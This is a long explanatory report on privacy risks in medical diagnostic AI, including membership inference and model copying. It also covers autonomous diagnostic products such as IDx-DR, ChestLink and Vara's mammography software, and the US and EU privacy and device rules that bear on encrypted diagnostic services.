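A diagnostic model can also leak information about the patients in its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. For a general chest X-ray model, the answer may reveal little more than which hospital the patient visited. But if a model was trained only on people with a certain disease, learning that a patient's record was included can reveal that the patient had that disease. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy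 risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model trained only on cancer patients that predicts from blood tests how well immunotherapy will work.

The study, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covered seven datasets. The largest image collection was MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 chest X-rays from 65,379 patients. The other six datasets contained mammograms, photographs of skin conditions, retinal images, electrocardiograms, emergency department records and additional chest X-rays.

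The attack relies on models being slightly more confident about records they have trained on. To measure this, the team trained 200 models on each dataset, each on a random half of the patients. For every record, they compared the confidence of the models that had trained on it with that of the models that had not. They first converted each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. The attack's AUROC for one record is then

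Φ((mean if trained − mean if not) / √(variance if trained + variance if not)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For example, suppose that the average converted confidence is 3 (a probability of 95%) with training on the record and 1 (73%) without it, and that both variances are 1. The AUROC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. If the averages differed by only 0.1, it would be 0.53, barely better than guessing.

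Each patient's score is the highest among their records, because identifying one record is enough. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates raises the score a little. By a rough calculation, a patient with 20 X-rays and no real leak would score about 0.58, which is far too low to explain the scores of the most exposed patients.

In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, even though the average over all records was close to guessing. Larger models exposed many more people, most clearly in the skin photographs:

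| Network | Image width in pixels | Patients with an AUROC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network | 64 | None |
| Larger residual network | 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 | 1 in 10 |

This dataset doesn't identify patients, so the team counted each photograph as one person. The Stanford chest X-rays showed a similar trend at a lower level. The last two rows suggest that larger images also increase the risk, and clinical systems often use images much wider than 128 pixels.

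Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published chest X-ray models using only one comparison model and no graphics processor. The attacks had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training records came from one hospital and the rest from another, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals.

Small groups were often more exposed, because a record has more influence on a model when the training data contains few like it. Among the 1% most vulnerable emergency records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared 126% more often than in the whole dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often and cancer patients 18%. Mammograms with a finding suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable images as in the whole dataset, although the model was trained only to judge breast density.

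The same memorisation can affect a patient's later care. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training a model on a patient's old records shifts its predictions for that patient's new ones, even if their health has changed. A model might therefore misdiagnose a patient because it has partly learned to recognise the patient instead of the disease.

### Why encrypting new scans doesn't help them

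Encrypted inference hides scans from the operator, but the attacker in a membership attack is a client trying to learn whether a particular record was used to train the model. Anyone with an account can encrypt that record, send it to the model and decrypt the score. The attack needs only one query, and the operator can't see whose record the query contains because it is encrypted.

Protection has to start during training. To achieve differential privacy, the training program limits how much each record can influence each update to the weights, then adds random noise to the update. Formally, if two training sets differ in one record, then for any collection of possible models, the probability that training on one set produces a model in that collection is at most e^ε times the probability for the other, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

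With ε at 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who starts at even odds can guess correctly whether a single record was in the training data at most 73% of the time. For a patient with ten X-rays in the data, ε can add up to 10, which raises the limit above 99.99%. In tests at ε = 1, Knolle and colleagues found that some patients' risk exceeded the single-record limit. They conclude that full protection requires counting all of a patient's records together.

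The loss of accuracy from differential privacy depends on the patient group. Knolle and colleagues cite several studies in which strong protection reduced accuracy very little, but they expect an unavoidable trade-off for rare diseases, because a model can learn an unusual case only if that case is allowed to influence it. The two claims are compatible because a rare disease hardly affects average accuracy. A vendor that uses differential privacy should therefore report accuracy for rare findings separately.

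Few hospitals use it so far, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Until more do, the researchers also want strict control over who can use a model and a check of the risk to individual patients before its release, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), where much of the study took place.

### Copying the model through its answers

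A client can also use the service to copy the vendor's model. It sends many images, decrypts the scores and trains its own network to reproduce them. The client doesn't need to know the correct diagnoses, because it uses the vendor's scores as labels.

Encryption makes this harder to stop. An operator that receives only ciphertexts can't look for accounts that send artificial images or the same X-ray with tiny changes, as the operator of an ordinary service can. Under CKKS, it also can't easily make the answers less informative, because it would have to round the scores or compare them with a cut-off while they were encrypted, which is difficult for the same reason as computing ReLU. Two-party computation can do the comparison exactly and reveal only whether the score is above the cut-off.

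For now, slow processing gives the vendor some protection. At 76.9 seconds per X-ray, 100,000 queries would take 89 days on one machine, but they would take only about 13 hours at the 0.46 seconds that ResNet20 took on a newer graphics processor. The operator would then have to rely on limiting the number of queries from each account, which is possible because it can still count them.

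## Systems that already issue diagnoses without a doctor's reading

The encrypted systems described so far return a score to the hospital, where a doctor can still read the scan before anyone acts on it. Regulators allow a few unencrypted products to issue results without that check. Three of them, listed from the easiest task to the hardest, are IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for one eye disease; ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays it classifies as normal; and Vara's software, which does the same for mammograms, where a missed cancer can be fatal.

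### One question about the retina

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as recommended, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues note in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). IDx-DR lets patients have the test at their family doctor's office. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore.

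A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks whether they are sharp and well placed. Separate detectors then look for tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A final algorithm combines their findings to decide whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. The others should have another test in 12 months, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*.

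The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices in 2017. The people who operated IDx-DR had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers graded the photographs without seeing the software's output, and the majority view became the reference diagnosis. The company, then called IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data was final.

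| IDx-DR's answer | Patients with more than mild disease | Patients with mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| No result because of image quality | 10 | 23 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test detects, and specificity is the share of disease-free patients that it correctly clears. Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, compared with 87.4% and 89.5% from the raw counts. The specificity differs because the team recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to include enough cases of disease, then corrected for this.

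The system narrowly exceeded its 85% sensitivity target, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The formal statistical test was only for sensitivity above 75%.

The 25 missed patients generally had less advanced disease. IDx-DR detected all 16 people with the most severe form, in which fragile new vessels grow, but missed 3 of the 19 whose thickness scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

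The software returned no result for 33 of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis, or 3.9%. The FDA's instructions require a retest or a referral for these patients, so they don't count as missed cases. If all 33 were referred to a specialist, total referrals would include 183 of the 208 patients with disease and 88 of the 644 who didn't need a specialist.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison with the software is rough, but it suggests that the examination the software replaces also misses cases.

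A specialist looks for more than one disease, though. The FDA's decision, reproduced by Innolitics, limits IDx-DR to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. It also warns that the software does not screen for glaucoma, so a patient can receive a correct negative result and still have glaucoma. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR didn't flag 6 of them.

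### Readable photographs on a remote server

IDx-DR already diagnoses patients remotely without a doctor reading the images. According to the FDA's decision, a program on the clinic's computer sends the photographs over a secure internet connection to the company's server in a data centre, which analyses them and returns the result. This design does not hide the photographs from the server's operator during the analysis. The FDA accepted ordinary data safeguards and did not require encrypted inference before allowing the software to diagnose patients on its own.

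Adding encryption to IDx-DR would be difficult at present. The system needs four photographs per patient, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which makes at least four million pixels before counting colours. The encrypted chest X-ray classifier took 76.9 seconds to process 4,096 numbers. IDx-DR also tells the operator within seconds whether to retake a photograph, while the patient is still at the camera. A clinic could run that quality check on its own computer, but the diagnosis would still need a much faster encrypted network or heavy compression, which could erase the smallest bulges in the vessels because they cover only a few pixels.

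Digital Diagnostics also assumes liability for the software's performance, as the American Medical Association's policy requires for autonomous AI, according to *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary that sets out the company's position. This is sensible, since a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't catch the software's errors. It is also unusual, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls it "innovative but exceptional". The same review gives the manufacturer's own count of more than 1,000 clinics using the system.

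### Fewer usable photographs in practice

At least one hospital has had a higher rate of unusable photographs than the trial did. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 10.5% of the patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%, so more than a third of patients got no diagnosis.

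The German team gave no eye drops to widen the pupils and allowed no retakes once the software had rejected a set of photographs. The US trial allowed up to six attempts, and nearly a quarter of the participants needed drops. On the first attempt, 64.7% of the US participants completed the photographs, almost the same as the 63.4% who got a diagnosis in Germany. The patients differed, but the retakes and drops, rather than the software, probably explain most of the gap between the two studies in the share of patients who got a diagnosis.

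Practice also affects image quality. One medical student's photographs were unusable for 46.9% of patients on the first day and for none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, they were unusable for 18.8%.

Among the patients who received a diagnosis, IDx-DR detected 94.4% of those with severe retinopathy. Compared with an eye doctor's examination through widened pupils, it rated the disease too severe in 41.0% of patients and too mild in 4.8%. For most of the patients whose disease it rated too mild, an eye doctor who looked only at the photographs also gave a milder grade, possibly because the damage was outside the area the camera captured.

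In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, two retina specialists agreed with all 795 of the software's negative results. This is strong evidence that the software misread the photographs in fewer than 1 in 200 of its negative results. But the specialists classified the same photographs, so they could not have found damage outside the area photographed.

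The estimated miss rate also depends on where doctors draw the line between mild and serious disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study that compared IDx-DR with specialists and found that IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* found that IDx-DR detected 141 of 142 patients who needed a referral but also flagged 191 of the 616 who didn't.

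IDx-DR now has competitors. The FDA cleared one, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

### Chest X-rays with nothing to report

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. This is a broader task, because a normal X-ray must be free of every disease that the image could show. ChestLink was the first product to receive a European CE mark for this use. A CE mark allows a company to sell a device in the European Union. ChestLink is a class IIb device, the second-highest of the four risk classes.

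The software writes a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal, and a radiologist reads all the others, so it doesn't have to name a disease. Because a missed disease could go untreated, while an unnecessary reading takes a radiologist a few minutes, developers set the cut-off so that the software clears an X-ray only when the signs of disease are very weak.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of software adjusted in this way, which report sensitivities above 99% and specificities of 28% to 67%. These ranges describe this kind of software in general, not ChestLink alone. How many X-rays such a product could take off a radiologist's list depends just as much on the patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of abnormal X-rays at 1% to 20%,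 a range that mostly concerns preventive examinations. A hospital treating sick people will have a far higher share. The next table assumes 1,000 X-rays and a sensitivity of exactly 99%.

| | Screening, 100 abnormal | Hospital, 700 abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared at 28% specificity | 252 | 84 |
| Normal X-rays cleared at 67% specificity | 603 | 201 |
| Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | 1 | 7 |
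| Share of all X-rays removed from the list | 25–60% | 9–21% |

The same software is much less useful in the hospital, where its normal reports are also less trustworthy. At the lower specificity, 1 in 13 of the hospital X-rays it clears is abnormal, compared with 1 in 253 of those from screening.

The harm those seven X-rays represent depends on what counts as abnormal. A healed rib fracture and an early tumour both count under a strict definition, but only the tumour needs treatment. Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. One study separated X-rays with no findings from "unremarkable" ones with minor findings. A product that clears both groups removes more work but must identify which findings are minor. Because definitions differ, two products advertised as having 99% sensitivity may not be equally safe.

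Even a truly normal X-ray can be falsely reassuring. Nash and colleagues describe a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. Software that processes only the image can't recommend that scan, because the reasons for it are in the doctor's request, which a radiologist can read along with the image.

British hospitals cannot legally use ChestLink this way because UK radiation rules require a human to sign off on every report, as Nash and colleagues explain. Nash and colleagues also note that nobody has settled who is liable when such software is wrong. Instructions for radiology AI usually make the clinician responsible, which makes little sense if no clinician was involved.

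### Mammograms that no radiologist opens

European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal. On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for software that can report some of these normal examinations on its own. According to the company's press release, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (VI Partners, 2026), the software is the first certified breast AI of this kind and is also in class IIb.

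The certificate covers organised screening of women without symptoms. The software reports examinations that it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads every other examination, so the software can't tell a woman that she has cancer or dismiss a suspicious mammogram by itself. The phrase "at least one" doesn't specify whether those examinations still get a second human reader. In October 2025 Vara received a separate CE mark for software that acts as an independent second reader, so a programme might combine the two.

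Vara writes that screening programmes won't adopt the system immediately because national guidelines must first allow it, so the certificate doesn't mean that women are already receiving these reports. Vara credits the certification largely to a monitoring system, which returns a site to full human reading if performance signals fall outside set limits.

The announcement and the press release both omit the two most important figures: how many examinations the software would clear and how many cancers would be among them. Both cite PRAIM, a German study published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 463,094 women, of whom 260,739 had their mammograms read with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They also called back slightly fewer women for further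 tests with AI support, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

PRAIM is good evidence that the software helps radiologists, but it did not test how the software performs without them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* makes this objection, which is strong because a radiologist can overrule the software in a supported reading. The radiologists also chose whether to use it. If they used it more often for suspicious mammograms, the AI group would have contained more cancers from the start.

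The body that certified the software may have seen more direct evidence. The Next Web reports that Vara has not named that body, so outsiders don't know what evidence it reviewed.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a more directly relevant Norwegian study, in which Moshina and colleagues applied a commercial AI model to 30,724 past tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography) examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the model rated as high-risk, their workload would have fallen by about 70%, but the model would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The commentary does not name the model, so this figure can't be taken as Vara's miss rate, though Vara's could plausibly be similar.

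### 10,000 examinations and 60 cancers

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. Overall accuracy is useless here, because software that called every mammogram normal would be 99.4% accurate. The miss rate, which is the share of cancers that the software clears, is the more important measure.

The programme needs 20,000 readings if two radiologists read each of its 10,000 examinations. If the software clears 7,000 of them, as in the Norwegian study, and two radiologists read each of the other 3,000, the programme needs 6,000 readings.

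| Miss rate | Cancers wrongly cleared | Cancers left for radiologists to find | Cleared examinations per missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 59.4 | 11,667 |
| 2.7% | 1.6 | 58.4 | 4,321 |
| 5% | 3 | 57 | 2,333 |
| 10% | 6 | 54 | 1,167 |

In double reading, a second radiologist may find a cancer that the first missed. If each radiologist independently missed 10% of cancers, the first would miss six out of 60, and the second would reduce that to 0.6 on average. In practice, radiologists tend to miss the same faint cancers, so the second reading helps less than this. When software with a 10% miss rate works alone, all six women receive a normal result. Their cancers are found when they notice a symptom or return for their next screening, often two or three years later.

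The 2.7% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on very few missed cancers. At 6 cancers per 1,000, the Norwegian examinations would have contained about 184, and the model would have cleared only five of them. The true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, or from roughly half a missed cancer to four in the example.

Even a low miss rate can leave many cancers undetected in a national programme. The press release gives Vara's volume as more than 250,000 screenings a month, while The Next Web found another company page that gives 150,000. If all of these screenings went through autonomous triage with the cancer and miss rates in the example, the software would miss 24 to 40 cancers a month.

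Whether this is worse than the current system depends on which cancers are counted. The Norwegian figure of 2.7% covers only cancers that radiologists found at screening, so by definition the radiologists missed none of them. It excludes interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a normal result. Software that flags some of those might save more women than it fails, provided the radiologist who then reads the mammogram agrees with it.

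### How radiologists compare with software in 2026

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study from March 2026, tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services and followed the women for 39 months, so it counted later cancers as well. Of all the cancers diagnosed in that period, the first radiologist to read each mammogram had identified 43.7% and the software identified 54.1%. Specificity was 95.2% for the radiologists and 94.3% for the software.

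If the 60 cancers in the example included those that appeared within 39 months, one radiologist would find about 26 of them and the software about 32. The software would raise a false alarm for about 90 more healthy women than the radiologist would. By this count, human readers miss many cancers, though some of those may have been invisible or absent when the mammogram was taken.

The result strengthens the argument for using software as one of the two readers. In a simulation, replacing the second radiologist with the software cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. The result doesn't directly support clearing mammograms without a radiologist, which would require a different cut-off. The software is also made for mammograms, so its success is weak evidence of how well general-purpose AI models that accept any kind of image would perform.

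When researchers tested the system live at 12 sites on 9,266 cases, without letting it affect care, the cases differed enough from the earlier data that the cut-off needed adjusting. A miss rate measured on old mammograms may therefore not hold at a new clinic. A change in the software's performance is also harder to notice in autonomous reading than in assisted reading, because no radiologist looks at the mammograms the software clears.

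### Drafts that a radiologist has to sign

In the United States, the most prominent radiology products of 2026 keep the radiologist and try to speed up the work. Aidoc's First Read analyses chest X-rays and drafts reports. The FDA granted it a breakthrough designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). In November, Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That software also takes account of earlier images and the patient's history, which could help with cases like the smoker with a normal X-ray.

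The FDA gives a breakthrough designation to devices that might diagnose or treat a serious condition better than existing ones. The company gets more contact with the agency during development and priority when it applies to sell the product. The designation is not an approval to sell the product, which must still meet the normal standards of safety and effectiveness. Harrison.ai states that its software is for investigational use only, and that just 16% of devices with the designation have ever received marketing authorisation.

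The early results come from the company itself. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in 49% less time. In an internal test of 14 important types of findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The second figure shows that the software can find things that people overlook, but it doesn't count two kinds of error. A draft can describe an abnormality that isn't there, or omit one that the radiologist would have noticed when writing the report from scratch. The time saved makes the second danger more serious. Patients lose nothing if radiologists finish in half the time because they type less. But if the time is saved by looking less carefully, the radiologist's signature protects patients less than it seems to, and the product is closer to autonomous reporting than its label suggests.

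### What the software replaces

Supporters of autonomous reading point first to the shortage of radiologists. The UK has 30% fewer than it needs, and the gap could reach 40% by 2028, according to Nash and colleagues. About 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. A drafting tool shortens each reading, but a radiologist still has to open every image. If software clears normal X-rays within minutes, radiologists don't have to open those images and have more time for patients who are ill. In a cluster-randomised trial, LumineticsCore also made specialist eye clinics more productive.

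Fatigue doesn't affect software, so it applies the same cut-off at night as in the morning. Its mistakes are equally consistent. A program that misses a certain type of tumour will miss it at every hospital that uses the program, whereas a radiologist with the same weakness affects only their own patients.

Whether a miss rate is acceptable depends on what the product replaces. For many people with diabetes, the alternative to IDx-DR is no eye examination at all, so a test that misses 13% of cases is still a great improvement. In European breast screening, the alternative is two radiologists, so Vara's software must meet a much higher standard, yet it has less published evidence of autonomous performance than IDx-DR had in 2018. ChestLink falls in between, because it may replace a report that would have come a month late or one that a radiologist would have finished the same afternoon.

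If software autonomously clears the easy X-rays, radiologists spend the whole day on difficult ones, which is more tiring. Nash and colleagues also fear that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become less confident about calling one normal, and that trainees may never learn to. They suggest mixing some of the cleared images back into the radiologists' lists, which would save less work but give radiologists a way to find the software's mistakes.

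Patients are also wary of autonomous AI. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow for Britain that would let a patient's doctor ask a radiologist to read any X-ray the software had cleared. This would help the smoker with the cough, whose doctor has a reason to doubt a normal result, but not a patient whose tumour has caused no symptoms yet.

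## Running a diagnostic service that cannot see its patients' images

The maker of autonomous software such as ChestLink remains responsible for it after approval. If the software clears an X-ray that shows a tumour, the maker has to find out why, which usually means looking at the X-ray. The operator of an encrypted service can see only the ciphertext. Safety law requires companies to know how their products perform on real patients, but privacy law encourages them to see as little patient data as possible.

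### A cloud provider without the key

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers hospitals and their business associates, the companies that handle patient records for them. A business associate must sign a contract with the hospital, protect the records and report breaches. Under guidance from HHS, the US health department, a cloud provider that stores encrypted records is still a business associate even if it has no key and can't read them.

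HHS reasons that encryption keeps records secret but doesn't keep them intact or available. Malware can corrupt encrypted records without decrypting them. The provider therefore has to secure the tools that control its servers, and it may not block the hospital's access to the data. The contract can leave other duties to the hospital, such as checking the identity of staff who open the records.

HIPAA exempts companies that only carry records, as the postal service does. HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit”* limits this exception to transmission. An operator that runs a neural network on encrypted scans also processes them, so it doesn't qualify.

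This weakens Soin and colleagues' argument that two-party computation could spare hospitals and vendors much of their legal work. A vendor could argue that its share of an X-ray is just random numbers. But the HHS guidance doesn't mention secret shares, so a cautious hospital would still sign a business associate agreement.

If someone steals records encrypted to HHS's standard but doesn't get the key, the operator doesn't have to report a breach to the hospital. It is unclear whether CKKS meets that standard, because HHS refers to technical publications on conventional encryption. The operator could also encrypt the stored ciphertexts with AES, but its servers would need the AES key to run the network, and a thief might take the key along with the records.

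### Personal data for the hospital, but perhaps not for the operator

The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, applies only to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In a remote diagnostic service, the hospital is normally the controller and the operator is a processor.

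The most important recent ruling on such data arose from the failure of Banco Popular Español in 2017. An EU body called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) afterwards collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte, which it had asked to carry out a valuation. Some of those affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB hadn't told them it was sharing their comments.

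In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone. It may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. But the SRB still had to tell people about the transfer of their comments, because that duty depends on what the SRB itself knew when it collected them. By the same logic, a hospital has to tell patients about the recipient of their scans, even if that recipient gets only ciphertext.

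The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national privacy regulators, considers that the GDPR can still apply to the operator of an encrypted service, although the ruling might seem to exempt an operator that can't identify anyone from a ciphertext. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published in draft in July, makes anonymity depend on the means each relevant organisation is reasonably likely to use, including means it could get only through a third party. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes a special rule for processors, under which the controller's perspective decides. Data that is personal for the hospital is therefore also personal for the operator, whether or not the operator could identify anyone.

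A commentary at eh.at gives an opposite example, in which a hospital sends data to an independent research institute. The data may be anonymous for the institute if it sets its own purposes and can't realistically identify the patients. A diagnostic vendor has a much weaker claim to independence, because it analyses each scan on the hospital's instructions. The line isn't always clear, though, since Deloitte was also carrying out a task that the SRB had given it.

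Even an independent operator would have to consider more than the ciphertext when judging whether the data is anonymous, because the draft's tests include whether someone can single out a record or link it to other information. If each patient had a separate evaluation key, the operator could use it to link that patient's visits. A key shared across the whole hospital would not allow this.

The consultation on the draft ended on 30 October 2026, so the wording may still change. Based on earlier EDPB guidelines, Sidley expects most of it to remain.

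### What the 2026 reforms changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change that would have helped encrypted services. Under its new definition, information is not personal for an organisation that can't realistically identify the person. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal* quotes a further sentence, under which the information doesn't become personal for that organisation just because a later recipient could identify the person.

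The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* records that the EDPB and the EDPS strongly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, arguing that it went beyond the court's case law. The member states rejected it. Their common position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds a provision on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

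The position is not yet law because negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until it has its own position. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in early October that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart. The reform has not yet changed the rules on encrypted scans.

An April draft, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), would have the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying a person. It would also extend controllers' duty of data protection by design to processors. An operator would then have to consider protective techniques itself, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. That could favour encrypted inference once it becomes cheap enough.

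The draft also largely preserves the GDPR's restrictions on important decisions made solely by automated means. These restrictions apply whether or not the images are encrypted. If software tells a woman that her mammogram is normal and no person has checked it, the hospital may need her explicit consent or a specific law that permits the practice.

### What the maker has to know after approval

Device rules place most duties on the manufacturer, which is usually the vendor. The EU's AI Act calls this company the provider and calls the hospital the deployer. The table lists the main duties for diagnostic AI.

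| Duty | US device rules | EU device rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | No general rule for logging each result | Records of complaints and surveillance | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| Monitoring performance | Complaint handling, with extra monitoring for some products | Active data collection throughout the product's life, with a yearly report for class IIb | Active data collection, which can use data from hospitals |
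| Reporting incidents | Within 30 days, or 5 working days in some urgent cases | Within 15 days, or 10 if a patient may have died because of the device | For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights |
| Human oversight | Depends on the authorised use | Depends on the approved purpose | People must be able to monitor, override and stop the system |

The EU device rules have applied since May 2021, and US quality rules based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect on 2 February 2026. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices have been postponed to 2 August 2028 by the AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus reform. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that the Commission split the reform in two, and that negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI part in May while the privacy part was still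 under discussion. The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

These rules generally don't require the maker to keep every patient's image. The AI Act requires logs that help trace risks and monitor the system, but the logs don't have to contain the scan. An encrypted service could record the time, the model version and a fingerprint of the ciphertext, while the hospital records the decrypted result under the same request number. Investigators could then match the two records.

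Human oversight is easier still, because the hospital can see both the scan and the result. The AI Act requires oversight that suits the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. It doesn't require a doctor to read every image, so it doesn't prohibit autonomous diagnosis.

Privacy law also allows manufacturers to see some patient images for safety work. HIPAA lets a hospital give a manufacturer patient information without the patient's authorisation for purposes such as reporting harm or monitoring an FDA-regulated product. The GDPR allows the use of health data to ensure the safety of medical devices if EU or national law provides for it. However, a service that promises to see no images has to arrange these exceptions in advance.

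### Six tasks without the images

Some of the operator's tasks can move to the hospital, and the operator can do others on encrypted data. The rest need images that the hospital agrees to disclose.

| Task | How an encrypted service could do it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unreadable images | Software at the hospital | The maker sees how many images fail, but not why |
| Spotting unfamiliar scanners or patients | Scanner details at the hospital, image features under encryption | Extra computing, and alarms that the maker can't explain |
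| Detecting drift | Counts from the hospital | The cause of a change |
| Comparing patient groups | Counts from several hospitals, added under encryption | Detail about individual errors |
| Investigating a missed cancer | Tests at the hospital, then disclosure of the image | That patient's secrecy towards the maker |
| Updating the model | A disclosed sample or training at hospitals | A steady supply of new images |

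The hospital should check that images are readable before encrypting them. If the operator ran this check on encrypted images, the result might arrive after the patient had left the room. The vendor would have to give the hospital its quality-check software, but this is less risky than handing over the diagnostic network because it reveals less of the vendor's work.

A hospital with both the encoder and decoder from the compression network that Kim and colleagues used could check each X-ray by rebuilding it and comparing the result with the original. At the compression level they chose, the example in their paper had a structural similarity score of 0.919, where 1 is a perfect match. A much lower score would suggest a badly taken X-ray or one unlike the training images. Kim and colleagues didn't test this use, and it wouldn't reveal a nodule lost in compression, because losing a few pixels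 hardly changes the score.

**Unfamiliar scanners and patients.** Image files normally name the scanner's make and model, so software at the hospital can check the scanner against a list of tested machines. It can check the patient's age the same way. These checks won't detect a familiar scanner with a new setting or a patient with an unusual implant.

The operator can look for such cases under encryption by measuring how far an image's features are from those of the training images. For each feature, it subtracts the training average, divides by the usual spread and squares the result. It then adds up the squares. CKKS supports every step because the averages and spreads are known numbers, and only one step, the squaring, multiplies encrypted values by each other.

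Suppose there are two features with averages of 4 and 10 and spreads of 1 and 2. An X-ray with features of 5 and 12 has a distance of 1² + 1² = 2. One with features of 8 and 4 has a distance of 4² + (−3)² = 25. The hospital decrypts the distance and, if it exceeds an agreed limit such as 9, sends the X-ray to a radiologist. The operator can't compare the distance with the limit for the same reason that it can't compute ReLU. It learns that an X-ray exceeded the limit only if the hospital reports it.

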